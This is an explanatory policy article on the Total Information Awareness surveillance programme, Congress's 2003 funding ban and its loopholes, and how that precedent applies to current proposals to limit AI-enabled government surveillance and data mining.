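# Total Information Awareness as a precedent for governing AI-enabled surveillance

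## What Total Information Awareness was and why it met such opposition

Total Information Awareness (TIA) was a United States Department of Defense research programme that aimed to find terrorists by searching many databases at once for signs that an attack was being prepared. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which handles the department's high-risk technical research, ran TIA from its Information Awareness Office, set up in January 2002. Congress cut off its funding in September 2003, after ten months of public controversy, though some of the work continued elsewhere. Because Congress intervened while TIA was still largely research, it is a natural precedent for limiting government use of artificial intelligence on personal records.

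The idea came from John Poindexter, a retired admiral with a doctorate in physics who had been President Ronald Reagan's national security adviser. A jury had convicted him of lying to Congress in the Iran-Contra affair, a scandal over secret arms sales to Iran, but an appeals court overturned the conviction. On 15 October 2001, five weeks after the September 11 attacks, he took the plan to DARPA's director, Tony Tether, under the title "A Manhattan Project for Counter-Terrorism". According to Government Executive's *Two controversial counter-terror programs share parallels* (2006), Poindexter suggested housing the team in a secret government facility behind high fences and concertina wire.

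The office took charge of sixteen projects, a few of which dated from the mid-1990s. They covered fields as different as machine translation, war games, face recognition and the early detection of disease outbreaks. Strictly speaking, TIA was the project that was meant to combine the others into one working prototype.

### How the search would work

In *Overview of the Information Awareness Office*, a speech to a DARPA conference, Poindexter (2002) compared finding people who plan attacks to finding submarines in an ocean of noise. These people have to travel, buy things and apply for documents, and each of these acts leaves a record. Poindexter called all such records together the "transaction space" and wanted to search it.

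DARPA's *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) gives the fullest account of the procedure. A "red team" of experienced analysts would imagine attacks on the United States, drawing on past cases and on guesses about how terrorists would adapt to new defences. For each attack, they would work out the necessary preparations and the transactions these would involve, such as buying airline tickets for a reconnaissance trip, paying for specialised training, or buying the ingredients of a bomb. Intelligence analysts would then look for this pattern of transactions in whatever databases the law allowed them to use, follow up links from anything they found, write competing explanations of it, and pass those to officials who would choose a response.

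The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) describes the plan as analysing everybody's transactions en masse and only then picking out individuals for ordinary investigation. The motivating example was the September 11 hijackers, who had done several things that were each lawful on their own. They had taken flying lessons in which they showed interest in level flight but not in take-off or landing, bought one-way tickets late and with cash, and received deposits from abroad.

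This is a pattern-based search, which starts from a pattern thought to indicate wrongdoing and looks for anyone who fits it. At a Pentagon press conference on 20 November 2002, a reporter gave the example of someone who withdraws a lot of money, buys a crop duster, and then buys chemicals that crop dusters do not normally spray (transcript in Department of Defense, *DoD News Briefing*, 2002). Pete Aldridge, the under secretary who oversaw DARPA, agreed that the programme aimed to find this sort of thing. Such a search begins with no suspects, so the software has to go through every buyer's records to find the few who match.

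A subject-based search instead starts from a known person or identifier and gathers the records held about them. *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006), by Jonas, an IBM engineer, and Harper, of the libertarian Cato Institute, also takes its example from the September 11 attacks. In late August 2001 the FBI was looking for Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, who had known ties to al-Qaeda. Nawaf al-Hazmi had booked his ticket with the same address and Visa card as Salem al-Hazmi, and Ahmed al-Nami had applied for a Florida identity card with an address that Nawaf al-Hazmi also used. All four men were hijackers. Jonas and Harper argued that before the attacks the authorities had needed link analysis, which traces a known person's contacts outward in this way. They conceded that they were judging with hindsight, but their argument is still a problem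 for TIA because its advocates had used the same hijackers as their main example.

TIA mixed the two methods. One component, Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery, was to start from people, places or organisations already under suspicion. In May 2003 Tether told a House subcommittee that DARPA was not pursuing "data mining", because analysts would supply the patterns and the software would not comb through records for unknown ones. In the American Civil Liberties Union's *Total Information Compliance* (2003), Jay Stanley objected that if an analyst's scenario involved garden hoses, the system would have to check everyone's purchases for them. Stanley seems to be right about whose records get searched. The search is pattern-based whether the software finds the pattern or an analyst supplies it, and pattern-based searching is also how Congress defined "data mining" in a 2007 reporting law.

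It was harder than it should have been to establish how much the research used real people's data. Aldridge first told reporters that the test data would be fabricated, then said that some of it was real, then insisted that there were "no privacy issues" because most of it was synthetic. When asked what the real data was, he did not know. *Total Information Awareness Programs*, a Congressional Research Service report from March 2003, gave Congress a clearer account. DARPA was testing some components on fictitious data that included mock terrorists, and others on real data at an Army intelligence site at Fort Belvoir, Virginia. The real data included information about Americans that intelligence agencies could already lawfully hold. By May, nine agencies and commands, including the CIA and the National Security Agency, had joined the experimental network, and working intelligence analysts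 were already using parts of TIA while it was still a research project.

### What it cost

Aldridge put the budget at $10 million for fiscal year 2003 and said he did not know where former senator Gary Hart had found a figure of $200 million a year. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, had counted $112 million for 2003 and $240 million over three years.

The disagreement was mostly about what to count. The Congressional Research Service found that the $10 million covered only integrating the parts into one system. DARPA requested $137.5 million for all the programmes of Poindexter's office in fiscal 2003, and the total for fiscal 2001–2003 was $317 million. EPIC's totals are close to the $110.6 million for the eight projects that DARPA had expressly tied to TIA. Hart's number matches none of these, though press reports had given just over $200 million for the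 three years combined.

None of the totals covers only the work that alarmed people. A good part of the $137.5 million went to translation software and protecting military networks, while the projects that the Service grouped as data mining and analysis accounted for $53 million. Which projects counted as TIA depended on how it was defined, and this became important once Congress tried to forbid it.

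### The problem of false alarms

Apart from privacy, there was reason to doubt that the search would work. Terrorists are very rare, so a system that wrongly flags even a small share of innocent people will flag far more of them than terrorists. The Congressional Research Service gave a hypothetical example. Suppose that DARPA has already narrowed its search to 1,000,000 records, 5,000 of which belong to terrorists. The software detects 30% of the terrorists but also wrongly flags 30% of everyone else. It would find 1,500 terrorists (30% of 5,000) and raise 298,500 false alarms (30% of 995,000). Investigators would have to look into 300,000 people, or 200 for each terrorist found.

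The Service compared this with a real trial of software for detecting credit card fraud, and the ACLU published its own calculation for the whole American population.

| | Card fraud (Congressional Research Service) | Terrorists, narrowed database (Congressional Research Service) | Terrorists, whole population (ACLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records or people searched | 500,000 | 1,000,000 | about 300,000,000 |
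| Wrongdoers among them | 100,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Detection rate | 50% | 30% | 99% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 30% | 1% |
| Wrongdoers found | 50,000 | 1,500 | 990 |
| False alarms | 80,000 | 298,500 | 3,000,000 |
| Investigations per wrongdoer found | 2.6 | 200 | about 3,000 |

The middle column is less damning than it looks. With both rates at 30%, the imagined software cannot tell terrorists from anyone else, so investigators who picked 300,000 names at random would expect to find the same 1,500. The ACLU's version makes the point better because its software is extremely good and the result is still unmanageable.

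DARPA replied that critics were exaggerating. It said analysts would focus each search using templates drawn from past attacks and captured documents, apply several techniques in turn, and treat someone as a suspect only after multiple checks, rather than arrest everyone flagged by a single sweep. This reply has some merit. If a second check were as accurate as the first and made independent mistakes, applying it to the ACLU's 3,000,990 people would leave about 30,000 innocent people and 980 terrorists; a third would leave about 300 and 970. But checks that draw on the same faulty records tend to make the same mistakes, and with the Service's 30% rates, no number of repetitions would improve the odds.

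The program's usefulness therefore depended on how well the real tools could distinguish terrorists from innocent people, which nobody knew. Credit card companies can refine their software using a constant supply of confirmed frauds, but there have been few terrorist attacks to learn from. In May 2003, DARPA reported to Congress that its tests on false alarms were just beginning and had produced no results yet.

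### The backlash

Poindexter had been describing the plan in public for months before it drew much opposition. In September 2002 the trade magazine Government Executive published *Terrorist-tracking tools* (2002), which mentioned credit card purchases, pilot's licences and science degrees as transactions of interest. The outcry came in November, when The New York Times reported on the system and then, on the 14th, printed *You Are a Suspect* (2002), a column by the conservative William Safire. He called the plan "the supersnoop's dream" and warned readers that it would overtake their personal freedom within weeks. Safire was badly wrong about the timing, since Aldridge put a usable tool several years away, but he did not invent the scale of the project's ambition. EPIC's *Total "Terrorism" Information Awareness (TIA)* quotes the project's call for "ultra-large all-source information repositories",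 and the office's motto was *Scientia est potentia*, "knowledge is power".

Aldridge's press conference six days later did little to calm critics. When a reporter asked whether every telephone call would enter the database, he answered, "Hypothetically, yes." He responded to questions about Poindexter's record and the program's safeguards by saying that Poindexter would only build the tool, and that the people using it would follow the same laws as before.

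Later reviewers blamed much of the damage on DARPA's handling of the programme. According to ASIS International's *Digging Deeper into Data Mining* (2004), the Pentagon's outside advisory committee called data mining a vital tool against terrorism but faulted DARPA for its apparent insensitivity to privacy and for describing the programme unclearly and inconsistently. The Pentagon's inspector general also thought the technology could prove valuable, but found that DARPA could have done more to minimise the risk of government abuse, according to Government Executive's *Pentagon failed to study privacy issues in data-mining effort, IG says* (2004).

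Better public relations would not have answered the main objection, though. Private companies held much of the data that TIA might one day search, and the ACLU argued that existing privacy law barely restricted the government's access to it, so a promise to obey current law offered little protection. Conservative talk radio hosts also asked what a left-leaning administration might do with such a system, and David Keene, chairman of the American Conservative Union, called it "official spying".

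In January 2003 Senator Russ Feingold introduced a bill to restrict data mining across several agencies. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon, proposed a narrower measure as an amendment to a large spending bill. The Pentagon tried to pre-empt the amendment by announcing two oversight boards on 7 February, but Congress passed it the following week. It gave the Secretary of Defense, the Attorney General and the Director of Central Intelligence 90 days to submit a detailed joint report on TIA's spending plans, likely effectiveness and effect on civil liberties, or the programme would lose its funding. The President could waive the cut-off by certifying in writing that the report was not practicable and that ending the research would endanger national security. A separate clause barred the Pentagon from deploying any part of TIA, or transferring it to another agency, without specific approval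 from Congress. That clause exempted military operations overseas and foreign intelligence work against non-Americans.

The Wyden amendment did not stop the research, although some newspapers reported that it had. DARPA had by then committed $7.4 million of the year's $10 million, and it delivered its report on 20 May, the deadline, so the funding cut-off never applied. The report recommended no changes to the law, but it renamed the programme Terrorism Information Awareness because the old name had "created in some minds the impression" that the government meant to compile dossiers on its citizens. Barry Steinhardt of the ACLU told The Washington Times (2003) that the government could not expect people to forget its earlier statements just because it had changed the name. A month later, Wyden was still "deeply concerned" (Mark, 2003, *Wyden Questions Pentagon's TIA Report*).

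In an appendix to the same report, DARPA had listed a small project called Futures Markets Applied to Prediction. It would have let traders bet on events such as political upheavals and terrorist attacks, and used the prices as forecasts. Congress had received the report in May, but the project became a scandal only in July, when Wyden denounced it as a federal betting parlour on atrocities and Tom Daschle, the Senate minority leader, asked how long it would be before traders tried to bring about the events they had bet on. The Pentagon dropped the project at once. The project would not have searched personal records, but it belonged to Poindexter's office, and he left DARPA in August 2003.

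## How Congress banned spending on the programme and what survived

In the summer of 2003, the two houses of Congress disagreed about whether to stop TIA's research, which the Wyden amendment had let continue. The Senate wanted to cut off the money altogether. The House version of the 2004 defence spending bill, printed in the Congressional Record's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003), allowed research to continue and, like the Wyden amendment, only stopped agencies from deploying or transferring parts of TIA without a new law.

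In September a conference committee, which reconciles the two houses' bills, sided with the Senate and wrote section 8131 of the final law. The Senate passed the bill 95–0, but the bill covered $368 billion of defence spending, so the vote is weak evidence of what senators thought about TIA. "The lights are out," Wyden said in Government Executive's *Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness*.

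### What section 8131 banned and allowed

The Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003) contains the full text of the ban. Subsection (a) forbade agencies to obligate (legally commit) money for TIA from "this or any other Act". Without the reference to other Acts, the Justice Department or the new Department of Homeland Security could have paid for the work from its own budget.

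The definition in subsection (c) was just as broad. It covered the programme under both of its names, "any successor program" funded by any part of the federal government, and the components that DARPA had developed. DARPA had already renamed the programme once, and under this wording it could not escape the ban by renaming it again or splitting it into parts. But Congress did not define "successor program", and the reference to components covered only what DARPA had built. Because the ban applied to TIA and its successors rather than to the practice of searching everyone's records, an agency that built a similar system from scratch could argue that its system was unrelated to TIA.

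The section also made a large exception for a programme of "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools for counterterrorism foreign intelligence", whose details were in a classified annex that only certain members of Congress could read. Congress expressly authorised this programme and paid for it through the National Foreign Intelligence Program, which funded the CIA, the NSA and other intelligence agencies. Congress would have had little need to exempt these tools unless someone thought they might count as part of TIA. Lawyers sometimes add exemptions out of caution, but readers of the public text had good reason to suspect that some of Poindexter's work was moving to the intelligence agencies.

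Subsection (b) allowed agencies to deploy the exempted tools only in military operations abroad, or in foreign intelligence work conducted "wholly overseas, or wholly against non-United States citizens". Wyden took this to mean that the government would not spy on law-abiding Americans at home. "Wholly" is a demanding condition, because an agency could hardly claim that a pattern-based search of records on both citizens and foreigners was aimed only at foreigners. But the limits did not cover research, and intelligence analysts had been using parts of TIA while it was still officially research. The limits also did not protect permanent residents or citizens abroad.

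In a statement accompanying the law, the conferees ordered DARPA to close the Information Awareness Office immediately. They let DARPA keep four of the office's projects: one for detecting disease outbreaks early, two on war games, and one for transcribing and translating foreign speech and text. They said none of these was part of TIA.

The House's bill was stricter on transfers than the final law, whose Section 8131 has no rule on them. The bill would have stopped agencies from handing over a finished component without a new Act of Congress, and its exception for foreign intelligence covered deployment but did not mention transfers. However, the House's rule applied only once a component was ready for use, so DARPA could have handed over unfinished prototypes.

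### How long the ban lasted

The ban probably lasted only a year, although Government Executive reported that the bill "permanently kills" the programme. The Congressional Research Service's *Regular Appropriations Acts* explains that Congress has written its regular spending laws for a single fiscal year since 1789. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, therefore presumes that a clause in such a law expires at the end of that fiscal year unless Congress clearly intended otherwise.

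*Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms, and Explosives* (2007), a GAO legal opinion about gun-tracing records, explains how to tell whether a spending ban is permanent. The words "this or any other Act", standing alone, refer only to other spending laws enacted in the same fiscal year. If Congress adds "with respect to any fiscal year", the ban becomes permanent. Section 8131, the ban on TIA spending, lacks the extra words that the gun-tracing clause had, so by this rule it expired on 30 September 2004 unless Congress renewed it.

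There is a case for reading the ban as permanent. An older GAO decision held that a clause can be permanent without explicit words about the future if its permanence is otherwise clear. It might also seem odd to ban "any successor program" for only twelve months, but a successor did appear within that time.

The House's version might have lasted longer because it made the deployment of TIA wait for a new law. In *B-277719* (1997), GAO found that a similar clause was permanent. That clause kept something from taking effect until a later Act expressly authorised it. Congress can also write that a ban applies to future years. For example, a draft 2027 defence spending bill from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) restricts the Pentagon's purchases of American flags with money from that Act "or any subsequent Act" funding the department.

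### What moved to the NSA

In February 2006, Shane Harris reported in National Journal's *TIA Lives On* that two of TIA's most important components had moved to the Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA). ARDA worked mainly for the NSA and had its offices at NSA headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland.

One of the two components was the prototype system that tied TIA's tools together. In late 2002, the consulting firm Hicks & Associates won a $19 million contract to build it. After Congress cut the funding, Brian Sharkey, a Hicks executive who had helped Poindexter pitch the original idea, wrote to subcontractors that "a new sponsor has come forward" and that the work would now be called Basketball. Another employee reminded staff to refer to TIA as terminated. The other component, Genoa II, which developed software to help teams of analysts and officials anticipate attacks, became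 Topsail.

The evidence that the work continued is strong. A public Pentagon document described Basketball in exactly the words of the 2002 contract for the TIA prototype. It also showed that Basketball was fully funded until at least September 2004 and was being tested at a centre that ARDA ran jointly with SAIC, the defence contractor that owned Hicks. In October 2005 SAIC won a $3.7 million contract for Topsail, and the announcement repeated the description of Genoa II almost word for word. Harris relied on unnamed intelligence sources to confirm that ARDA was the new sponsor and that Topsail was Genoa II, but the documents fit what they told him.

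It is less clear how much of TIA survived. Michael Hirsh of Newsweek, quoted by SourceWatch, cited two officials in reporting the same month that the "core of TIA" continued as Topsail. Harris described Basketball as the core and Topsail as a tool to help people work together and make decisions. Neither report established that anyone went on to build the part that had alarmed the public, a system for searching Americans' purchases and travel. Topsail was close to cancellation by then, according to the Air Force laboratory that managed its contracts.

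There is also no public evidence, including in Harris's documents, that the NSA used TIA's tools in its domestic eavesdropping. Robert Popp, Poindexter's former deputy, denied that the NSA had done so as part of his research. When asked whether it might have used the tools separately, he said, "I can't speak to that."

Outsiders also cannot tell whether the transfers were legal. If Basketball was the programme described in the classified annex, Congress had authorised it. Otherwise, it looks very much like the kind of successor Congress had banned, and it was receiving money in the year the ban covered. The October 2005 contract for Topsail is easier to defend because the ban had probably expired by then.

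In February 2006, two and a half years after announcing the end of the programme, Wyden asked at a Senate hearing whether Poindexter's projects had moved to other agencies. John Negroponte, the Director of National Intelligence, and Robert Mueller, the head of the FBI, said they did not know. Michael Hayden, Negroponte's deputy and until recently the NSA's director, offered to answer in closed session.

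### Whether the ban did more harm than good

Some critics of the ban argue that it ended TIA's open research on protecting privacy while work on the search tools continued in secret. They are at least partly right, because none of the four projects that the conferees let DARPA keep concerned privacy, so whatever privacy research Poindexter's office had sponsored could not continue at DARPA. The prototype that moved to ARDA included privacy protections, but Harris wrote only that ARDA "may have" dropped them or scaled them back. If ARDA kept them, the main loss was that outside researchers could no longer examine the work.

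Defenders of the ban can reply that it stopped what people had objected to. DARPA never completed a system for searching the population's everyday transactions, and the intelligence agencies could not lawfully use the exempted money to deploy such a system against citizens at home. This is an achievement, although the ban may not be the only reason for it. The tools were years from completion, nobody had shown that they could identify terrorists, and the outcry alone might have discouraged the Pentagon from going further.

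Meanwhile the NSA was already collecting Americans' communications in secret. The Department of Justice's *Legal Authorities Supporting the Activities of the National Security Agency* (2006) acknowledged that, after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush had responded by authorising the agency to intercept international communications into and out of the United States if it had linked one of the parties to al-Qaeda. The NSA was also gathering records of domestic phone calls in bulk. None of this depended on TIA, so section 8131 did not affect it. Congress and the press spent months in 2003 debating TIA, a research project that DARPA had described at conferences, but they did not debate the NSA's surveillance because almost nobody knew about it. The public learned of the interception only in December 2005.

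### Two later attempts

One later system that resembled TIA broke a general privacy rule. The Department of Homeland Security was developing ADVISE, software to find links and patterns in very large collections of data. Federal law requires agencies to assess the effect on privacy before they use new technology to handle personal information. Reviewers within the department found that it had tested ADVISE on real people's data without completing these assessments, and the department closed the programme in 2007. The rule applied whatever a system's name or origin, so nobody had to prove that ADVISE was a successor to TIA. But the assessment is only a procedure, and the department could have continued the programme if it had completed the assessments on time.

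The other attempt was a ban on funding surveillance already in operation. In June 2013 the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden revealed that the agency was still collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. The following month Representative Justin Amash, a Michigan Republican, proposed an amendment to the defence spending bill that would have barred spending on collecting the records of people not under investigation. The House rejected it by 217 votes to 205 on 24 July. Had it passed, it would still have needed the Senate's approval and the President's signature.

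Amash's proposal defined the banned activity by what the government did, so the NSA could not have evaded it by changing a code name. It was also much harder to pass than section 8131. TIA was an unfinished project with an unpopular manager, whereas intelligence officials could tell members of Congress that the phone records were already helping to protect the country. Congress ended the bulk programme two years later through an ordinary law, the USA Freedom Act, which let the government ask phone companies for specific records instead.

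### Proposals to ban AI surveillance

In June 2026 Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, proposed applying the funding ban to artificial intelligence. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Foushee, 2026) would add it to the annual defence authorisation bill, which sets military policy and is separate from the spending bill. It would bar the Defense Department from spending money to buy, develop or operate an AI system for domestic surveillance that would require a warrant if a police officer did it, or that would violate the Privacy Act of 1974 or the department's own privacy directive. The definition of domestic surveillance would include tracking, profiling and predictive analytics, either within the United States or directed against citizens and permanent residents anywhere.

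In some ways this is better drafted than section 8131. It covers an activity, so renaming a project would not avoid the ban. It protects permanent residents and applies to development as well as use. Foushee would have required the Secretary of Defense to certify every year that the bans were still suitable, which suggests they were meant to last.

The exception for intelligence is looser than the one in 2003, though. The section would not limit the Secretary's authority to conduct "lawful foreign intelligence activities", and it does not require these to be wholly overseas or wholly against foreigners. This exception matters a great deal because the NSA is part of the Defense Department. The ban also mostly bars spending on conduct that existing law already restricts. The warrant test does not stop an agency from using AI to analyse data it can lawfully obtain without a warrant, for instance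 by buying it.

Under the rule the House Rules Committee drafted for the bill in June, members could offer only the amendments the committee had listed, so filing an amendment did not guarantee a vote on it. Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026), a California Democrat, had secured several AI provisions in the version of the bill that came out of committee, but they dealt with the use of force, staff training and the reporting of AI incidents, and none restricted domestic surveillance. She voted against the bill in committee because it did too little to constrain the President's use of the military.

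The House passed the authorisation bill by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. In mid-October the Senate still had only a committee's version, which *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares with the House's. The 2027 defence spending bill, where a funding ban would more usually appear, was further behind, and the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still working from a draft in mid-November.

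### Applying section 8131 to the merging of federal databases

On 20 March 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to eliminate "information silos". The order called for "full and prompt access" to all unclassified agency records, according to the digital rights group EFF, which is suing the government over access to personnel records. Its stated purpose was to remove duplication and inefficiency and to better "detect overpayments and fraud". The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team first led by Elon Musk, did much of the early work. A White House spokesman confirmed that DOGE was combining data from different agencies, and The Washington Post reported that it wanted a single central database.

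Brookings' *Privacy under siege* (2025) compares this effort with TIA and finds the government's justification weaker. Poindexter had a definite aim, whereas the administration offered only general statements about waste and fraud. Anti-fraud work can at least be judged by its results, and one early result was poor. DOGE's anti-fraud checks on benefit claims made by telephone marked only two of 110,000 claims as probably fraudulent and slowed the processing of retirement claims by 25%.

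Section 8131 does not apply to the information-silos project, which is neither a version of TIA nor built from DARPA's components. The section has also probably expired. But suppose Congress passed it again with the information-silos project in place of TIA.

| Part of the 2003 ban | Effect on TIA | Effect on the merging of databases |
|---|---|---|
| No money for the named programme | Cut off projects with their own budgets at DARPA | Leaves little to cut, since agencies can share existing records using existing staff |
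| Successors in any agency | Covered a renamed TIA | Reaches every federal agency, but it is unclear which data sharing counts as a successor |
| Components | Covered the tools that DARPA had developed | Misses commercial software, or bans software that agencies also need for routine work |
| Exception for approved tools | Let counterterrorism work continue in secret | An exception for detecting fraud would cover the project's whole stated purpose |
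| Limits on deployment | Protected citizens at home | Would stop most of the merging, because the records are mainly about people in the United States |
| Closure of the office | Ended Poindexter's office | Closing DOGE would leave the order, and any merged data, in place |

The greatest difference is in the funding. In 2003 Congress could find TIA in the budget of one office, whose projects had names, managers and contracts. Merging Social Security and tax records might take only an agreement between two agencies and some of their employees' time, at a cost that never appears as a separate budget item. If "any other Act" means only spending laws enacted in the same fiscal year, as GAO holds, agencies could also pay for the work with unused funds that Congress had provided in earlier years.

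Contractors can also make a spending ban harder to enforce. EFF cites a report that the administration hired Palantir, a data-analysis company, to combine data from several agencies, including the departments of Homeland Security and of Health and Human Services. Each agency can buy such software under its own contract and describe it as modernisation or fraud prevention. An auditor who reviewed each contract separately might find nothing resembling a central database, even if the agencies' systems could share all their data. A company could also develop new features with its own money, and a ban on federal spending would not apply until an agency paid to use them.

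Congress could instead forbid agencies to spend money on combining records collected for different purposes. The Privacy Act already restricts such sharing, and by June 2025 opponents had filed at least twelve lawsuits alleging that disclosures to DOGE had violated it. But the Act lets an agency share records without people's consent for a "routine use", as long as the use is compatible with the reason for collecting them. Agencies define these uses themselves by publishing a notice and inviting comments. Brookings concludes that the government could arguably build a central database lawfully by publishing enough notices, all citing fraud prevention. Foushee's amendment covers only the Defense Department. Even if it covered every agency, the part that relies on the Privacy Act would still permit any sharing that the notices had made lawful.

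## How the 2007 reporting law works and what agencies leave out

Four years after the TIA ban, Congress passed a milder law, the Federal Agency Data Mining Reporting Act of 2007. It lets agencies continue data mining as long as they describe it to Congress and the public every year. The Act covers the whole government and has no expiry date, so it avoids two weaknesses of section 8131. But it defines data mining narrowly, and each agency decides whether its programmes fit the definition.

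### From a moratorium to a report

Senator Feingold proposed a moratorium on data mining in January 2003, but in 2007 he asked only for yearly reports on it. In *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions*, Feingold (2007) assured the Senate that his new bill would not end funding for any programme or set rules for using the technology. He argued that Congress had stopped TIA but still knew little about other data mining programmes. GAO had counted nearly 200 federal data mining programmes in May 2004. More than 100 of them used personal information, and 29 were for investigating terrorists or criminals. Congress had learned about these programmes haphazardly, often from the press. Feingold said yearly reports would let Congress weigh the costs and benefits of each programme and judge whether new privacy rules were needed.

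Senator Patrick Leahy, a co-sponsor, complained that a similar bill in the previous Congress had received no attention. This time Congress included the measure in a large law that carried out the recommendations of the 9/11 Commission. President Bush signed the law on 3 August 2007.

The Act differs from Feingold's bill in important ways, although EPIC (2025), in a review of how agencies have followed the Act, writes that Congress adopted the bill without amendment. Feingold had told the Senate that he did not want reports on anti-fraud programmes "that do not rely on personally identifiable information". Congress went further and exempted any programme whose only purpose is to detect fraud in government, even if it searches personal records. Feingold's bill would have let agencies withhold only classified information, but Congress added three more categories.

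### What the Act requires

The text is in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*. It defines data mining as a programme of "pattern-based queries, searches, or other analyses" of one or more electronic databases that meets three conditions:

- A federal agency, or someone acting for it, is trying to find "a predictive pattern or anomaly indicative of terrorist or criminal activity".
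- The searches are not "subject-based" and do not retrieve information by using personal identifiers or other "inputs associated with a specific individual or group of individuals".
- The purpose is not "solely" to detect fraud, waste or abuse in a government agency or programme, or to protect a government computer system.

An agency that uses or develops anything meeting all three conditions must report seven things about it:

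1. what the activity is, what it is for and, where appropriate, when the agency plans to deploy it;
2. the technology, including why the agency treats a given pattern as a sign of terrorism or crime;
3. the sources of the data;
4. how well the activity works or is likely to work;
5. its effect on privacy and civil liberties;
6. the laws that govern the information;
7. the agency's policies for protecting privacy and due process, such as ways to seek redress, and for keeping the data accurate.

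The 2007 Act requires agencies to answer good questions. If it had been in force in 2003, DARPA would have had to justify the patterns it treated as signs of an attack and estimate how well they worked, at a time when its tests on false alarms had produced no results.

The public does not see all the answers, though. Agencies put classified information, sensitive law enforcement information, proprietary business information and trade secrets in an annex that only certain congressional committees may read. An agency could easily argue that the patterns it searches for are sensitive, since criminals who knew the patterns could avoid matching them. A company that sells software to the government could call its methods a trade secret.

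The first reports were due within 180 days of enactment, by 30 January 2008, and agencies must update them at least once a year. The law sets no penalty for missing the deadline, filing an inadequate report or filing nothing. An agency that does no data mining as the law defines it does not have to say so. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether an agency that files nothing has nothing to report or is ignoring the law.

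### Which searches count

The table applies the law's definition to five searches. Feingold's speech and the intelligence agencies' practice both support the answer on link analysis. No known ruling covers the other searches, so those answers are interpretations of the law's text.

| Search | Must the agency report it? | Deciding words |
|---|---|---|
| A TIA-style hunt through everyone's purchases for signs of a planned attack | Yes | "predictive pattern or anomaly" |
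| Link analysis starting from a named suspect | No | "not subject-based" |
| An AI model's summary of one person's purchased location data | No | "inputs associated with a specific individual" |
| Matching records across merged databases only to find fraud against the government | No | "solely" |
| A scan of free public web pages for signs of crime | No | "without payment of a fee" |

TIA would have counted as data mining under the Act. Tether had told Congress that it was not data mining because analysts would supply the patterns. But the Act covers attempts to "discover or locate" a pattern, and searching a database for a pattern supplied by an analyst is an attempt to locate it. The Act also covers development, so DARPA could not have avoided it by calling TIA research.

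Whether the agency must report a search of the location data depends on the question the analyst asks. If the analyst told the same AI model to find every phone that moved like a drug courier's, the agency would have to report it. The case is harder if the analyst gives the model one known smuggler's movements and asks who else in the country moves the same way. The model would search everybody's records, as TIA would have done, but the agency could argue that the search was exempt because its input came from a specific individual. Congress wrote the exemption with address and passport look-ups in mind, and AI makes it easy to turn one person's records into a pattern to search for.

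Going by the government's stated purpose, the fraud exemption would cover much of the current merging of federal databases. An agency would lose the exemption if it also used the matches to look for drug traffickers, because detecting fraud would no longer be its sole purpose. It would also lose the exemption if it used them to find people who have overstayed a visa, but it could argue that the reporting law doesn't apply because overstaying is generally a civil matter, not "criminal activity".

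Congress exempted free web pages by leaving them out of the law's definition of a database. This does not extend to other records that an agency searches alongside them. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a searchable archive of free pages that an agency buys from a broker.

### What the public has learned

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has published some of the most informative reports. It named three programmes in 2008. Its 2011 report described systems for screening travellers and freight and for analysing trade data, according to Privacy SOS's *Welcome to the USA, data subject!*. DHS software might, for example, select a passenger for extra screening if they fly to Bogotá without luggage and return with some, according to the Huffington Post's *CIA Skips Congressionally Mandated Data Mining Report* (2013). In a later report, DHS explained that two airport security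 programmes, Silent Partner and Quiet Skies, could select travellers because their journeys matched intelligence about how terrorists travel.

Some of this was already public, since DHS often referred readers to privacy assessments it had published separately. But agencies do not have to update those assessments every year, whereas the data mining reports bring the programmes together and should show what has changed. The report for 2021, for example, identified a new programme of continuous immigration vetting for Operation Allies Welcome, which resettled Afghans evacuated that year.

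That report came out late. DHS acknowledged that it had not submitted its 2020 report "as planned" and covered both years in one document dated August 2022. According to EPIC (2024), DHS posted the document in August 2023, two months after EPIC had requested it under the Freedom of Information Act, and did not tell EPIC it had done so until late December. The finished report had apparently gone unpublished for a year, though EPIC's request may not have caused its release. DHS said it was working on reports for 2022 and 2023, but it had published neither by November 2025. Its newest available report therefore covered a period that ended before the release of ChatGPT.

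The public has learned more about the department's use of AI from a separate inventory. DHS disclosed almost 200 uses there in December 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Findings from an Analysis*, and had shut down a handful of AI programmes by the end of that year. A March 2024 White House memorandum had required agencies to identify the AI systems that affected people's rights or safety and to stop using any they could not bring up to minimum standards, as Just Security explains. This duty was stronger than the 2007 Act's because an agency could lose the use of a system, but it was also easier to undo because a president can replace a memorandum without asking Congress.

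Other departments have kept reporting. The Department of the Treasury's *2025 Consolidated Annual Privacy and Civil Liberties Report* contains data mining reports for the Internal Revenue Service, the Alcohol and Tobacco Tax and Trade Bureau, and the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network.

### Why the intelligence agencies report so little

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the intelligence agencies, has long maintained that most of what it does falls outside the law's definition of data mining. The Federation of American Scientists noted in April 2010 that ODNI was already telling Congress it used link analysis, which the definition did not cover. ODNI's *2024 Data Mining Report*, published in January 2026, repeats that the office "does not engage" in data mining as defined and adds that its earlier reports had indicated the same.

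ODNI's *2021–2023 Data Mining Report* says that the office "does not always engage" in data mining and acknowledges that one research programme, Deep Intermodal Video Analytics, met the definition. The programme developed software that recognises what people are doing in live video without identifying them. It ended in May 2022, so it does not contradict what ODNI reported about 2024.

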